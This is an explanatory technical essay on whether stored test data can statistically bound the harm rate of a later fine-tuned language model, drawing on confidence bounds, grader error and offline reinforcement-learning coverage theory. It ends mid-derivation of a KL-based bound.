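# Whether a Fixed Evaluation Dataset Can Bound the Harm Rate of a Later Fine-Tuned Model

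## What would it take for old test data to bound a new model's harm rate?

A fixed evaluation dataset is a stored set of prompts, conversations, or already graded outputs used to test a language model. Developers build these datasets to find out how often a model produces harmful text, such as working instructions for fraud. They also often fine-tune their models, which means training a finished model further on new examples or feedback, and the new version may answer the same question differently. Testing each version takes time and money, so developers have good reason to rely on old results.

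Whether those results prove anything about the new version is a statistical question, and researchers in offline reinforcement learning study a version of it. They work on how to judge or improve a decision rule with data that a different rule produced, as when a hospital judges a new treatment plan using the records of patients it treated under the old one. They call such a rule a policy, meaning that it gives the probability of each action in each situation. A language model is a policy too, with the prompt as the situation and the answer as the action. The earlier model produced the old data, and the fine-tuned model is its successor.

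### Harm rates, estimates and bounds

A language model writes by drawing one token (a word or part of a word) after another at random, so the same prompt can get a harmless answer on one try and a harmful one on the next. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, therefore define risk prompt by prompt, as the probability that an answer drawn from the model is harmful. The harm rate is the average of that probability over prompts:

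H(π) = Σₓ ρ(x) Σᵧ π(y | x) h(x, y)

Here ρ(x) is how often prompt x occurs, π(y | x) is the probability that the model answers it with y, and h(x, y) is 1 if the answer is harmful and 0 if not. A harm rate is a definite number only when the prompt distribution and sampling settings are specified.

Testing one answer per prompt can greatly understate how many prompts can produce a harmful answer. Angell and colleagues gave several safety-tuned models 313 harmful requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark. When Llama-3.1-8B generated the most likely token at every step, 1.6% of the requests got a harmful answer. When they randomly sampled 10,000 answers to each request from the same model, 74.0% of the requests got at least one harmful answer. The second figure is not a harm rate, because a request with a 1 in 10,000 chance of a harmful answer on each draw has a 63% chance of producing at least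 one in 10,000 draws. But it does mean that most of the requests that looked safe on a single try had some chance of getting a harmful answer.

An estimate of the harm rate is a best guess from the sample. A 95% confidence upper bound is a stronger claim, because it comes from a procedure that, whatever the true rate, sets the limit too low in at most 5% of repetitions. In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) criticize earlier work on rare harmful outputs for offering only estimates, with no guarantee of accuracy. The difference matters most when a test finds no harmful outputs. The estimate is then zero, which is implausible for a large language model, while the bound stays above zero by an amount that depends on the size of the test.

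*Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) frames the same requirement as a hypothesis test. The tester starts by assuming that the failure rate is at or above some tolerance, and certifies the model only if the data contradict this strongly enough. This keeps the chance of certifying an unsafe model below a level chosen in advance.

### Three kinds of fixed data

Stored test material leaves the successor with more or less to do.

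| Fixed data | What stays fixed | What the successor writes |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded corpus | Prompts, the earlier model's outputs and their harm labels | Nothing |
| Prompt set | Prompts | Every answer |
| Prefixes | The opening of each conversation, including the earlier model's turns | The continuation |

Using a recorded corpus doesn't require running the successor. The StrongREJECT requests are a prompt set, so each model that Angell and colleagues tested wrote its own answers to them, and each set of answers needed fresh grading. For prefixes, the main example is OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), which takes conversations between users and a released model Y, cuts each one off after a user's message, and has a candidate model X write the next response. In its notation, r(X→Y) is the frequency of a given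 misbehaviour in these spliced conversations, and r(X) is its frequency after X is released. The two can differ because Y wrote the earlier turns in the spliced conversations.

The usual terms for the underlying distinction are on-policy and off-policy. An evaluation is on-policy if the model under test produces the behaviour that the grader sees, and off-policy if something else produced it. Formal definitions for language models appear in an essay on hermeneutics, the theory of interpretation. Razeghi (2026), in *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves*, argues that a principle such as "avoid harm" does not settle its own application. Faced with a doubtful request, a model may refuse, ask what the user means, or answer with a caveat, and how often it does each of these is visible only in text that it generates itself. Razeghi sets two joint distributions of prompts and answers side by side:

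P(x, y) = ρ(x) π(y | x)  (the model's own answers)

Q(x, y) = ρ(x) q(y | x)  (the answers in the corpus)

The on-policy risk is the average loss under P, and the off-policy risk is the average loss under Q. If the loss is the harm label, the on-policy risk is the successor's harm rate, and the off-policy risk is the harm rate of the people or models that wrote the corpus.

Razeghi writes both risks as functions of the tested model's parameters, but the off-policy risk does not depend on them. A successor that refuses every request and one that grants every request have the same off-policy risk on the same corpus. So a recorded corpus can bound a successor's harm rate only if we also know something about how far the successor's answers depart from the recorded ones. For example, Razeghi bounds the gap between the two risks using the total variation distance between P and Q (the largest difference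 between any one event's probability under P and under Q).

Both distributions also use the same ρ. Razeghi notes that paired-preference corpora such as HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF meet this condition automatically, because they hold two answers to each prompt. That is true for claims about the corpus's own prompts, but the condition becomes an assumption when the claim is about live users, who may ask other things.

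When the fixed dataset contains only prompts, the new model writes its own answers, so the answers are on-policy, but the prompts stay the same. When it contains conversation prefixes, the new model writes only the next turn, and the earlier assistant turns remain off-policy.

### The best case: 10,000 outputs and no harm

Suppose first that nothing changes between the test and the claim. A developer draws 10,000 prompts independently from the distribution of interest, takes one output for each, and a perfect grader finds no harm in any of them. If the true harm rate is p, one output is harmless with probability 1 − p, and n independent outputs are all harmless with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean result would have had only a 5% chance:

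(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. For n = 10,000, the bound is 3.0 in 10,000. Nazeri and colleagues use a two-sided version, which splits the 5% between an upper and a lower limit and gives 3.7 in 10,000 for the same data. One harmful output would raise the one-sided bound to about 4.7 in 10,000.

The clean test still cannot exclude a harm rate of 3 in 10,000, which comes to 300 harmful outputs a day if the model produces a million. Tighter limits need proportionally more data. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) puts the floor of its experiments at about one occurrence in 200,000 messages. Excluding a rate that high by the formula above would take about 600,000 clean outputs.

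The bound carries over to a later claim only under these conditions:

- the same model
- the same prompt distribution, with independent draws from it
- the same sampling settings
- the same grader, with no missed harm

The first condition fails as soon as the developer fine-tunes the model. The p in the formula is the harm rate of the model that generated the 10,000 outputs, and the derivation involves no other model. The other conditions can fail even if the model doesn't change.

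Sampling the same prompt repeatedly can break independence. Drawing 100 outputs from each of 100 prompts also gives 10,000 outputs, but suppose 1% of all prompts always produce harm and the rest never do. The harm rate is then 1%, yet a random draw of 100 prompts misses every harmful one 37% of the time. In the worst case, the repeats add no information and the bound is about 3%, the same as for 100 independent outputs and a hundred times weaker than for 10,000. *New Report*, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in February 2026, makes the matching distinction for benchmark scores between benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the questions in the set, and generalized accuracy, which is performance on the wider population of similar questions. Estimates of generalized accuracy have wider error margins because they also depend on which questions happened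 to be chosen.

The bound also depends on sampling settings such as temperature, which controls how readily a model picks less likely tokens. Nazeri and colleagues sampled one model on one prompt at two temperatures and found no harmful outputs at 0.7 and four at 1.0. If a developer tested at the lower temperature and released at the higher one, the bound would apply to a different distribution of outputs from the one the released model produces.

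### When the grader misses harm

Feng and colleagues describe a grader by two numbers. Its true positive rate (TPR) is the share of harmful outputs that it flags, and its false positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless outputs that it flags. The share of all outputs that it flags is then

flagged rate = FPR + (TPR − FPR) × true rate

If a grader misses half of all harmful outputs and never flags a harmless one (TPR 0.5, FPR 0), the flagged rate is half the true rate. Finding no flags in 10,000 outputs then bounds the flagged rate below 3 in 10,000 and the true rate below 6 in 10,000, twice the bound from a perfect grader. In general, the developer divides the bound on the flagged rate by the TPR. This bound still holds if the grader raises false alarms, because the flagged rate is always at least the TPR times the true rate, but false alarms make 10,000 outputs without a flag unlikely.

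*Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025) contains a milder real case. Human experts checked 270 responses and found 26 harmful ones that the automatic judge had passed. The paper gives the false negative rate as 9.6%, which is 26 divided by all 270 responses. The experts considered roughly 196 responses harmful, and the judge missed about 13% of those. A miss rate of that size would raise the bound from 3.0 to about 3.5 in 10,000.

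That correction is small, but it depends on knowing the TPR for the right outputs. Feng and colleagues estimate it from a small sample with human labels. At a harm rate of 3 in 10,000, a random sample of 100 outputs has a 97% chance of containing no harmful ones, in which case it can't be used to estimate the TPR. The developer then has to measure the TPR on harmful outputs from another source, perhaps another model, and hope that it is similar for the new model. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) gives some reason to doubt that it will be. The paper compared four automatic judges with human labels on the outputs of four models under adversarial attack, and found the judges only slightly better than chance on average. The human labels covered only outputs that another automatic judge had already flagged as harmful, which are hard to classify, so the result should not be read as an error rate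 for everyday traffic. But one cause the paper identifies, that a judge validated on one model's writing style can do worse on another's, applies directly to a successor.

Changing the grader between the old test and the new claim changes what the harm rate measures. Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, ran six automatic graders on the same human-labelled responses to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. On a set of 330 responses without outright refusals, the best grader wrongly flagged 3.9% of the failed attacks. The human labels confirmed only 64.7% of the responses that JailbreakBench's grader flagged as successful attacks. Both datasets in the study are small and in English, but Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, also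 found high disagreement between judges on the same output, and found judges less reliable on financial advice than on violence. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that for reasons like this, many published comparisons of attack success rates compare different quantities.

### Coverage of answers and coverage of prompts

Suppose the prompts, settings and grader are suitable and only the model has changed. Whether the old data can bound the successor's harm rate then depends on the density ratio of each answer, which is the successor's probability of giving that answer divided by the earlier model's. If the earlier model gives an answer once in 1,000 tries and the successor gives it once in 10, the density ratio is 100.

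Angell and colleagues use such ratios to measure rare harm efficiently. They sample answers from a deliberately unsafe version of a model and weight each answer by its probability under the tested model divided by its probability under the unsafe version. The method requires that every answer the tested model could give also has some probability under the unsafe version. They can arrange this because they choose which model to sample from, and they pick one that often gives harmful answers. But a developer with an old corpus only has outputs from a model trained to be safe, which seldom gave the harmful answers that would reveal most about its successor.

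A probability above zero is also not enough in practice. Suppose the earlier model gives a class of harmful answers once in a million outputs and the successor gives them once in a hundred. A corpus of 10,000 outputs from the earlier model has about a 1% chance of containing any. The corpus will very probably be clean, and the bound of 3 in 10,000 will be correct for the earlier model, but the successor's harm rate will be at least 1%, more than 30 times that bound. The corpus lacks coverage, which requires that the data contain, often enough, what the policy in question would do. Offline reinforcement learning measures the shortfall by the largest ratio of the policy's density to the data's, called the concentrability coefficient.

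Drawing fresh answers from the successor removes this problem for single prompts, but a similar problem remains with the prompts themselves. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each StrongREJECT request 25 times, without trying to trick the tested models. For Llama-3.1-8B, one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes had an estimated harm probability of about 1 in 8 million in its original wording and 28% in its worst rewording. The 28% is the highest of 25 attempts, not a typical result, but a tester using only the original wording could not have discovered it, however many answers they drew.

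In a conversation, covering the situations a model will face also requires covering its responses, because the situation at the third turn includes what the model said at the first and second. If a new model answers an opening question more freely than the earlier model did, users may ask follow-up questions that no user asked the earlier model. Stored prefixes from the earlier model's conversations cannot contain those questions.

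## When does a fixed batch of data cover a policy that did not produce it?

Offline reinforcement learning measures coverage over pairs of a situation and an action taken in it. Both parts matter because a policy's earlier actions help determine the situations it meets later, just as a model's answers in a conversation affect the follow-up questions it gets.

The usual formal setting is a Markov decision process, which consists of situations s, actions a, a rule that gives the probability of each next situation, and a reward between 0 and 1 at each step. To study harm, one can set the reward to 1 for a harmless answer and 0 for a harmful one. The value J(π) of a policy π is its average total reward, with a reward t steps ahead multiplied by γᵗ. The discount factor γ is below 1 and determines how many steps matter, which is roughly 1/(1 − γ), or ten steps for γ = 0.9.

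### Occupancy and concentrability

A policy's occupancy is the share of its time that it spends on each pair. Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*, write it as

d^π(s, a) = (1 − γ) Σₜ γᵗ P(sₜ = s, aₜ = a; π)

The factor 1 − γ makes the shares add up to 1. The dataset has a distribution of its own, μ(s, a), which gives the frequency of each pair in the process that produced the records. The single-policy concentrability coefficient is the largest ratio between the two:

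C^π = max over (s, a) of d^π(s, a) / μ(s, a)

If a pair takes up 2% of the policy's steps and 0.1% of the data, C^π is at least 20. If the policy ever does something that the data can't contain, C^π is infinite. It equals 1 only when the policy's occupancy matches the data exactly.

The all-policy coefficient is the largest of these numbers over every policy:

C = max over π of C^π

A finite C requires the data to contain every pair that any policy could reach, including actions that no sensible policy would take. For a safety corpus, this would require the earlier model to have written every kind of harmful answer with some regularity. Much of the theory before 2021 nevertheless assumed all-policy coverage, because an algorithm searching through many policies needs accurate estimates for whichever one it picks. A developer evaluating one successor needs only that successor's C^π to be small.

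Rashidinejad and colleagues also note that the ratio may exceed the limit on some pairs, as long as the policy spends only a small share of its time on them. The analysis then includes that share as a separate error.

### Weaker measures of coverage

A single rare pair can make the largest ratio enormous. Zhu, Rashidinejad and Jiao (2023), in *Importance Weighted Actor-Critic for Optimal Conservative Offline Reinforcement Learning*, therefore use a squared average. With w(s, a) for the ratio d^π(s, a)/μ(s, a), their coefficient is

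C₂^π = √( Σ μ(s, a) w(s, a)² )

Its square is the ratio averaged over the policy's own behaviour, so a pair with a huge ratio adds little if the policy seldom visits it. The square is at most C^π. Subtracting 1 from the square gives the chi-square divergence, which is the variance of the ratio under the data.

Zhu and colleagues illustrate the difference with two actions. The second action appears in the data with frequency ε², and the policy takes it with frequency ε. The largest ratio of policy frequency to data frequency is therefore 1/ε, which grows without limit as ε shrinks, while C₂^π never exceeds √2. Their algorithm finds a policy that does nearly as well as any policy covered in this squared sense, with a shortfall that shrinks in proportion to 1/√N for N records.

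That helps with estimating average reward, but much less with estimating the rate of a rare harm. If ε is 0.001 and the second action is a harmful answer, the successor gives that answer once in 1,000 outputs and the earlier model gives it once in a million. C₂^π is still about 1.4, but a corpus of 10,000 outputs from the earlier model will very probably contain no harmful answers. An error on the scale of 1/√N would be 0.01, ten times the harm rate the developer is trying to detect.

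Another measure depends on what the analyst is trying to estimate. A value function gives the expected future reward from each pair, and the analyst usually searches for it within some class F of candidate functions, such as all linear functions of certain features. For a candidate f, let T^π f be the immediate reward plus the discounted average of f at the next situation under the policy. The true value function equals its own T^π f, and for other candidates the difference f − T^π f is the Bellman error. The Bellman-consistent coefficient compares the size of that error in two places:

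C_B^π = max over f in F of [ average of (f − T^π f)² under d^π ] / [ average of (f − T^π f)² under μ ]

The data can omit a pair without penalty if every candidate that is wrong there is also wrong on the recorded pairs. This advantage shrinks as the class grows, and Zhu and colleagues show that C_B^π approaches the largest ratio when F is expressive enough, as a large neural network may be. In their comparison of guarantees under this measure, the only method with the 1/√N rate needs too much computation to be practical, and a practical method has a slower rate of N^(−1/3).

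Feature coverage is the weakest condition. It represents each pair as a vector φ(s, a) of d numbers, with length at most 1, and requires the recorded vectors to vary in every direction. Formally, the smallest eigenvalue of the average of φφᵀ over the data must be well above zero, and its largest possible value is 1/d. For one-step decisions, this is enough for linear regression to recover a linear reward function, with a squared error in the coefficients of order d/n for n records. It is not enough for longer sequences of decisions, as the lower bounds below show.

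### Pessimism and what it guarantees

Suppose an algorithm has to choose the best of several answers from old records. Picking the answer with the highest average reward is risky, because an answer that someone tried once, with a lucky result, has a perfect average. Rashidinejad and colleagues prove that this can go badly wrong even when the best answer makes up more than 90% of the data. Their remedy is pessimism, which means ranking answers by a lower confidence bound instead of the average. The algorithm subtracts a penalty that depends on N(a), the number of times the answer a appears:

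b(a) = √( log(2A/δ) / (2N(a)) )

Here A is the number of possible answers and δ the accepted chance of error. With 10 answers and δ = 0.05, an answer tried once with reward 1 gets a penalty of 1.73 and a score of −0.73. An answer tried 1,000 times with an average reward of 0.5 gets a penalty of 0.05 and a score of 0.45, so it ranks higher.

To see why this works, write r̂ for the recorded average, r for the true one, and â for the chosen answer. If every penalty is at least as large as the error it guards against, then for any other answer a

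r(â) ≥ r̂(â) − b(â) ≥ r̂(a) − b(a) ≥ r(a) − 2b(a)

The chosen answer is worse than a by at most 2b(a), which is small if a appears often in the data, no matter how poorly the data cover everything else.

For sequences of decisions, the algorithm works backwards from future rewards:

1. Split the data into batches, one for each round, and start with a value of zero for every situation.
2. For each recorded pair, average the rewards and count which situations followed.
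3. Add the discounted value of those next situations, taken from the previous round.
4. Subtract a penalty that shrinks with the square root of the number of times the pair appears.
5. In each situation, choose the action with the highest result, and keep the change only if it raises that situation's value.

Suppose C^π is the concentrability coefficient of a comparison policy π, meaning the policy against which the guarantee measures the learned one. With S situations, the learned policy π̂ falls short by at most about

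J(π) − J(π̂) ≲ √( S C^π / ((1 − γ)⁵ N) )

on average over datasets. Rashidinejad and colleagues state the theorem for the optimal policy and note that their analysis extends to any other. Solved for the sample size, a shortfall of at most ε takes about

N ≈ S C^π / ((1 − γ)⁵ ε²)

records, leaving out constants and logarithms. With 1,000 situations, a coefficient of 10, γ = 0.9 and a tolerated shortfall of 1 out of a maximum value of 10, that comes to a billion records. Part of this is slack in the method: their lower bound for any algorithm works out at around 9 million in the same example. But in both formulas the requirement grows in proportion to the number of situations, and for text every different preceding text is a different situation.

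For single prompts and answers, where γ = 0, the upper and lower bounds on the number of records needed match up to logarithmic factors, and the main term is S(C^π − 1)/ε². With 1,000 prompts (S) and a coefficient (C^π) of 10, a shortfall (ε) of one in 1,000 would take about 9 billion records.

The result guarantees that the learned policy competes with any covered comparison policy. It might seem that a developer could name the successor as the comparison policy and get a bound on its harm rate, but the inequality points the wrong way. For single answers with reward 1 for harmless and 0 for harmful, J is 1 minus the harm rate H, so

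H(π̂) ≤ H(π) + ε, and therefore H(π) ≥ H(π̂) − ε

This gives a floor under the successor's harm rate, when the developer needs a ceiling.

Pessimism does provide a ceiling on the harm rate of the policy it learns. With high probability, the value that the algorithm computes for that policy is below the true value. This holds because the algorithm chose the policy by penalizing whatever the data lacked. Ordinary fine-tuning applies no such penalty, so the old data must cover the successor's behavior, as they would have to for any other policy the algorithm did not choose. If the earlier model refused every request in the dataset, for example, a pessimistic learner would refuse too, and its low harm rate would not bound the harm rate of a successor that complies.

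### Why coverage alone can fail

Guarantees that grow with the number of situations are useless for text, so researchers add assumptions that let data about one situation inform another. The usual assumption is realizability, meaning that the class F contains the true value function. Realizability and varied data are enough to learn from a moderate sample in ordinary prediction problems, but not in problems that involve sequences of decisions.

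Wang, Foster and Kakade (2020), in *What are the Statistical Limits of Offline RL with Linear Function Approximation?*, assume that every policy's value function is linear in d known features and that the data cover those features as well as possible. They prove that evaluating a given policy over H steps to within a constant error can still require on the order of (d/2)^H records, or 10 billion for 20 features and 10 steps.

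The proof uses a process with d/2 ordinary situations and one special situation at each step. For d = 20, the features of the special situation are the sum of the features of the ten ordinary ones under one of the two actions, divided by √10. If each ordinary situation-action pair has value v, linearity gives the special situation a value of √10 · v. The data contain only ordinary situations, but these vary in every direction of the feature space, so feature coverage holds even though the policy starts in a special situation absent from the data. Each step back from the end multiplies the value by √10, so over ten steps it grows by a factor of 100,000. The policy is therefore worth 0 if the final reward averages 0, and 1 if it averages 0.00001. Since each individual reward is 1 or −1, telling these averages apart takes about 10 billion samples of the final reward.

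Evaluation fails here because the policy visits situations that are missing from the data, and linear extrapolation multiplies every small error at each step backward. Wang and colleagues show that evaluation succeeds if the policy's distribution stays close to the data's at each step, but their error bound contains the product of the mismatches at all the steps. A mismatch of 1.1 at each of 50 steps gives a factor of about 117, and a mismatch of 2 gives about 10¹⁵. They also point out that the policy that generated the data can always be evaluated, since its average reward is on record. Under a weaker linearity assumption, however, they prove an exponential lower bound for evaluating other policies, even with data from a fixed policy.

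Even a stronger notion of coverage does not guarantee that a small dataset is enough. Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, give an example in which the all-policy coefficient is at most 16 and the analyst knows that the true value function, which is the same for every policy, is one of two candidates. Any algorithm still needs a number of records that grows at least as fast as the cube root of the number of situations.

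In their construction, one opening action leads to a known reward and the other to a random member of a hidden group of intermediate situations. There are two versions of this world:

- Half of the intermediate situations belong to the group, and each leads to a rewarded ending a quarter of the time.
- A quarter of them belong to it, and each leads to a rewarded ending half of the time.

Entering the group is worth twice as much in the second version as in the first. But the data sample all intermediate situations evenly, including those outside the group, which no policy can reach. The rewarded ending therefore follows one eighth of these records in both versions, and Foster and colleagues choose the remaining probabilities so that the other endings match too. An analyst can tell the versions apart only by seeing the same intermediate situation several times, which takes more data when there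 are more situations. Foster and colleagues call this over-coverage, because irrelevant records make the relevant ones hard to pick out. The argument applies both to evaluating the policy that enters the group and to learning the best policy.

If the data came from running policies in the same environment, every record comes from a reachable situation. Foster and colleagues show that learning a good policy remains hard even then. The required sample size grows either as a power of the number of situations or exponentially in the concentrability coefficient or the number of steps. Zanette had published another lower bound in 2021, which is exponential in the number of features. Foster and colleagues explain that no dataset could satisfy concentrability in Zanette's construction, so that result left open whether good coverage would help.

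In these proofs, the data consist of separate steps, each with a situation, an action, a reward and the next situation. Tkachuk, Weisz and Szepesvári (2024), in *Trajectory Data Suffices for Statistically Efficient Learning in Offline RL*, instead use whole trajectories, recorded from start to finish. They still assume all-policy concentrability and linear value functions for every policy, and prove that about C⁴H⁷d⁴/ε² trajectories are enough to learn a nearly optimal policy, however many situations there are. Their method skips situations in which the choice of action hardly matters, because the remaining process is then easier to model with linear functions. A whole trajectory includes both the rewards collected during the skipped stretch and the situation that follows it, while separate steps do not show which rewards led up to which situation. The result covers only the amount of data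 needed, and no one knows whether an efficient algorithm exists. With C = 2, H = 10, d = 10 and ε = 1, the formula gives 1.6 trillion trajectories before constants.

Having whole trajectories does not, in general, make evaluation possible with a small sample. Tkachuk and colleagues report a 2024 result by Jia and colleagues, who assumed whole trajectories and concentrability, but assumed a linear value function only for the policy being evaluated. The required sample size is then exponential in the number of steps.

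The positive results for separate steps rest on stronger assumptions. Chen and Jiang showed in 2019 that concentrability suffices if the class F is Bellman complete, meaning that applying T to any candidate in F gives a member of F. In 2021, Xie and Jiang needed only realizability of the class, but they required the data to cover every situation that could follow any pair, including pairs that no policy can reach.

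| Result | Data and coverage | Value functions | Task | Records needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Separate steps, feature coverage | Linear for every policy | Evaluation | Exponential in the number of steps |
| Foster and colleagues | Separate steps, all-policy concentrability | Realizable for every policy | Learning and evaluation | Grows with the number of situations |
| Chen and Jiang | Separate steps, all-policy concentrability | Bellman complete | Learning | Polynomial |
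| Xie and Jiang | Separate steps, stronger coverage | Realizable | Learning | Polynomial |
| Tkachuk and colleagues | Whole trajectories, all-policy concentrability | Linear for every policy | Learning | Polynomial |
| Jia and colleagues | Whole trajectories, all-policy concentrability | Linear for the evaluated policy only | Evaluation | Exponential in the number of steps |

When the data consist of separate steps with all-policy concentrability, success depends on Bellman completeness. When they consist of whole trajectories, the positive result depends on linearity for every policy. Tkachuk and colleagues expect evaluation to be no harder than learning under their assumptions, but their theorem covers only learning. A developer with recorded conversations usually has whole trajectories, but all-policy coverage and a harm predictor that is correct for every possible model are much harder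 to obtain.

*When is Realizability Sufficient for Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning?* (Zanette, 2023) bounds the error in evaluating a given policy when the class contains its value function but may not be complete. The bound depends on the size of the class, on concentrability, and on how far T maps candidate functions outside the class. Zanette shows that incompleteness can multiply the amount of data needed, because the violation shrinks as the estimate approaches the true function. Earlier analyses treated any incompleteness as an error that remains however much data one collects. Because the bound still depends on concentrability, the result does not help when the data do not cover the successor.

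### What coverage means for text

For a language model that writes one token at a time, the situation is the prompt x plus all the tokens so far, and the action is the next token. Each action simply adds a token to the text, so there is only one way to arrive at any given text. Write π₀ for the earlier model and π₁ for the successor. If both receive the same prompts, the prompt probabilities and discount factors cancel from the ratio of their occupancies, which leaves

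d^π₁ / d^π₀ = Πᵢ π₁(yᵢ | x, y₁…yᵢ₋₁) / π₀(yᵢ | x, y₁…yᵢ₋₁)

The occupancy ratio is the product of the per-token ratios. The successor's concentrability coefficient is the maximum of this product over all texts, finished or unfinished.

If the successor always picks a token that the earlier model picks half the time, each token multiplies the ratio of their probabilities by 1/0.5 = 2. After 20 tokens, which is about one sentence, the ratio is 2²⁰ = 1,048,576, so the earlier model would write that exact sentence about once in a million tries. Smaller differences also produce large ratios over longer outputs. A factor of 1.1 per token reaches about 14,000 after 100 tokens, and 1.01 reaches about 21,000 after 1,000.

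Covering every policy is hopeless on this scale. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10¹⁰⁰ different texts of 20 tokens. The earlier model's probabilities for these texts add up to at most 1, so at least one text has a probability of 10⁻¹⁰⁰ or less, and a policy that always writes that text has a coefficient of at least 10¹⁰⁰. Foster and colleagues make an exception to their lower bound. Concentrability and realizability are sufficient when the action fully determines the next situation, as it does within a single answer. This exception is of limited help here because text doesn't provide the concentrability.

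The ratio for an exact text can overstate the problem, because harm depends on what an answer means and many texts mean the same thing. If both models always refuse, but the earlier model chooses evenly between two wordings at 20 points where the successor always uses one of them, the text ratio is 2²⁰ while the ratio for refusals as a group is 1. A group's ratio is an average of the ratios of its texts, so it can never exceed the largest of them. Using it to bound harm requires assuming that answers within the group are harmful equally often whichever model wrote them. That is reasonable for plain refusals but doubtful for a group such as "answers that comply", since the successor may comply in more detail.

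A related shortcut is to treat the whole answer as one action. The problem then has only one step, so the lower bounds for long sequences no longer apply. Wang and colleagues note that ordinary regression works in this case if the reward is linear in the features and the data cover them. In practice, the developer would train a harm predictor on the old labels and apply it to the successor's answers. This requires running the successor, and the predictor must be accurate on answers unlike those it was trained on. Automatic graders have the same difficulty with a new model's writing.

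Conversations add text that neither model wrote. Suppose the earlier model gives a certain first answer with probability 0.1, the user then asks a particular follow-up question with probability 0.02, and the model gives a harmful reply with probability 0.01. For the successor, let the two model probabilities be 0.4 and 0.05, while the user behaves as before:

(0.4 × 0.02 × 0.05) / (0.1 × 0.02 × 0.01) = 4 × 5 = 20

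The user's 0.02 appears in both the numerator and the denominator, so it cancels. The factors for tool output, such as results from a search engine or a program that the model runs, cancel too. An agent that reads a file of 10,000 tokens and writes 20 tokens therefore adds only 20 factors to the product.

The cancellation requires users and tools to respond to the same conversation in the same way, whichever model is taking part. It fails if a tool changes between versions, or if users press the successor harder after the same refusal because they have heard it is more permissive. The ratio then gains a factor for each changed response. The developer can rarely compute these factors, because nobody knows the exact probability of a user's next message.

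The number of factors in the product depends on what the dataset fixes. A recorded corpus has one factor for every token the earlier model wrote. With conversation prefixes, the successor writes the last turn, so only the earlier assistant turns contribute factors, and three recorded turns of 100 tokens each still leave 300. A prompt set contains no tokens from the earlier model, so the product is empty and the only ratio left is between the distribution of stored prompts and the distribution of prompts the successor will receive in use.

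## How does coverage turn into a numerical bound on harm?

Let q be the earlier model's harm rate and p the successor's, and suppose that both models answer prompts from the same distribution and face the same grader. The density ratio w = π₁(y | x) / π₀(y | x) links the two rates. If the earlier model could have produced everything that the successor produces, then multiplying and dividing each term of the successor's harm rate by π₀(y | x) gives

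p = Σ ρ(x) π₀(y | x) w(x, y) h(x, y) = q × (average of w over the earlier model's harmful outputs)

If the earlier model's harmful outputs have an average ratio of 100, p is 100 times q. A developer who has kept both models can compute w for any text by multiplying the ratios of its tokens. The average over harmful outputs is much harder to estimate, because a safety-trained model produces few of them and a clean corpus contains none. A useful bound on p has to replace that average with a quantity the developer can compute without knowing which outputs are harmful.

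### Four bounds on the successor's harm rate

If no output has a ratio above C, the average over harmful outputs can't exceed C either. This gives the ratio bound:

p ≤ Cq

Here C is the successor's concentrability coefficient, the maximum of the ratio over every text the successor could write, including texts nobody has seen. Fine-tuning methods that clip the ratio discourage large values but do not rule them out.

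The chi-square bound uses the spread of the ratios instead of their maximum. Over the earlier model's outputs, w averages exactly 1, so p − q is the covariance between w and the harm label h. A covariance is at most the product of the two standard deviations, which are √χ² for w and √(q(1 − q)) for h. Therefore

p ≤ q + √(χ² q(1 − q))

The KL bound starts from the fact that p − q, like the difference in any event's probability, is at most the total variation distance between the two models. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, limits the distance to √(KL/2), where KL is the average of ln w over the successor's outputs, in nats. Therefore

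p ≤ q + √(KL/2)

For the uncovered-mass bound, the developer chooses a limit C and splits the successor's outputs at it. Outputs with a ratio of at most C contribute at most Cq to the harm rate. The others make up a share U(C) of the successor's outputs, and in the worst case all of them are harmful:

p ≤ Cq + U(C)

### A small KL divergence and a hundredfold rise in harm

Suppose that the models choose among three answers to every prompt.

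| Answer | Earlier model | Successor | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe answer A | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| Safe answer B | 0.0999 | 0.19 | 1.90 |
| Harmful answer | 0.0001 | 0.01 | 100 |

The KL divergence is only 0.074 nats and the chi-square divergence is 1.07, but the harm rate has risen from 0.0001 to 0.01. In practice the developer wouldn't know q exactly. If a test of 10,000 outputs found no harmful ones, the developer could conclude with 95% confidence only that q is below 0.0003, so the table gives each bound for both the exact q and this upper limit.

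| Bound on p (true value 0.01) | q = 0.0001 | q below 0.0003 |
|---|---|---|
| Ratio, C = 100 | 0.010 | 0.030 |
| Chi-square | 0.0105 | 0.018 |
| KL, by Pinsker's inequality | 0.192 | 0.193 |
| Uncovered mass, C = 2 | 0.0102 | 0.0106 |

The ratio bound is exact in the first column because the harmful answer happens to have the largest ratio. It is also the most sensitive to uncertainty about q, since it multiplies any error in q by 100. The uncovered-mass bound barely changes with q, because almost all of it comes from the 1% of the successor's answers with a ratio above 2, and that share doesn't depend on q.

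The KL bound is loose for two reasons. KL weights each log ratio by how often the successor gives the output, so the hundredfold increase in a rare answer adds only 0.01 × ln 100 = 0.046 nats. Pinsker's inequality also adds the same allowance to q whether q is large or tiny. The developer would need a KL of at most 0.000002 nats to reduce that allowance to 0.001.

A sharper inequality removes the second problem. Sorting the outputs into just two groups, harmful and harmless, can't increase the KL divergence, so

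p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)) ≤ KL

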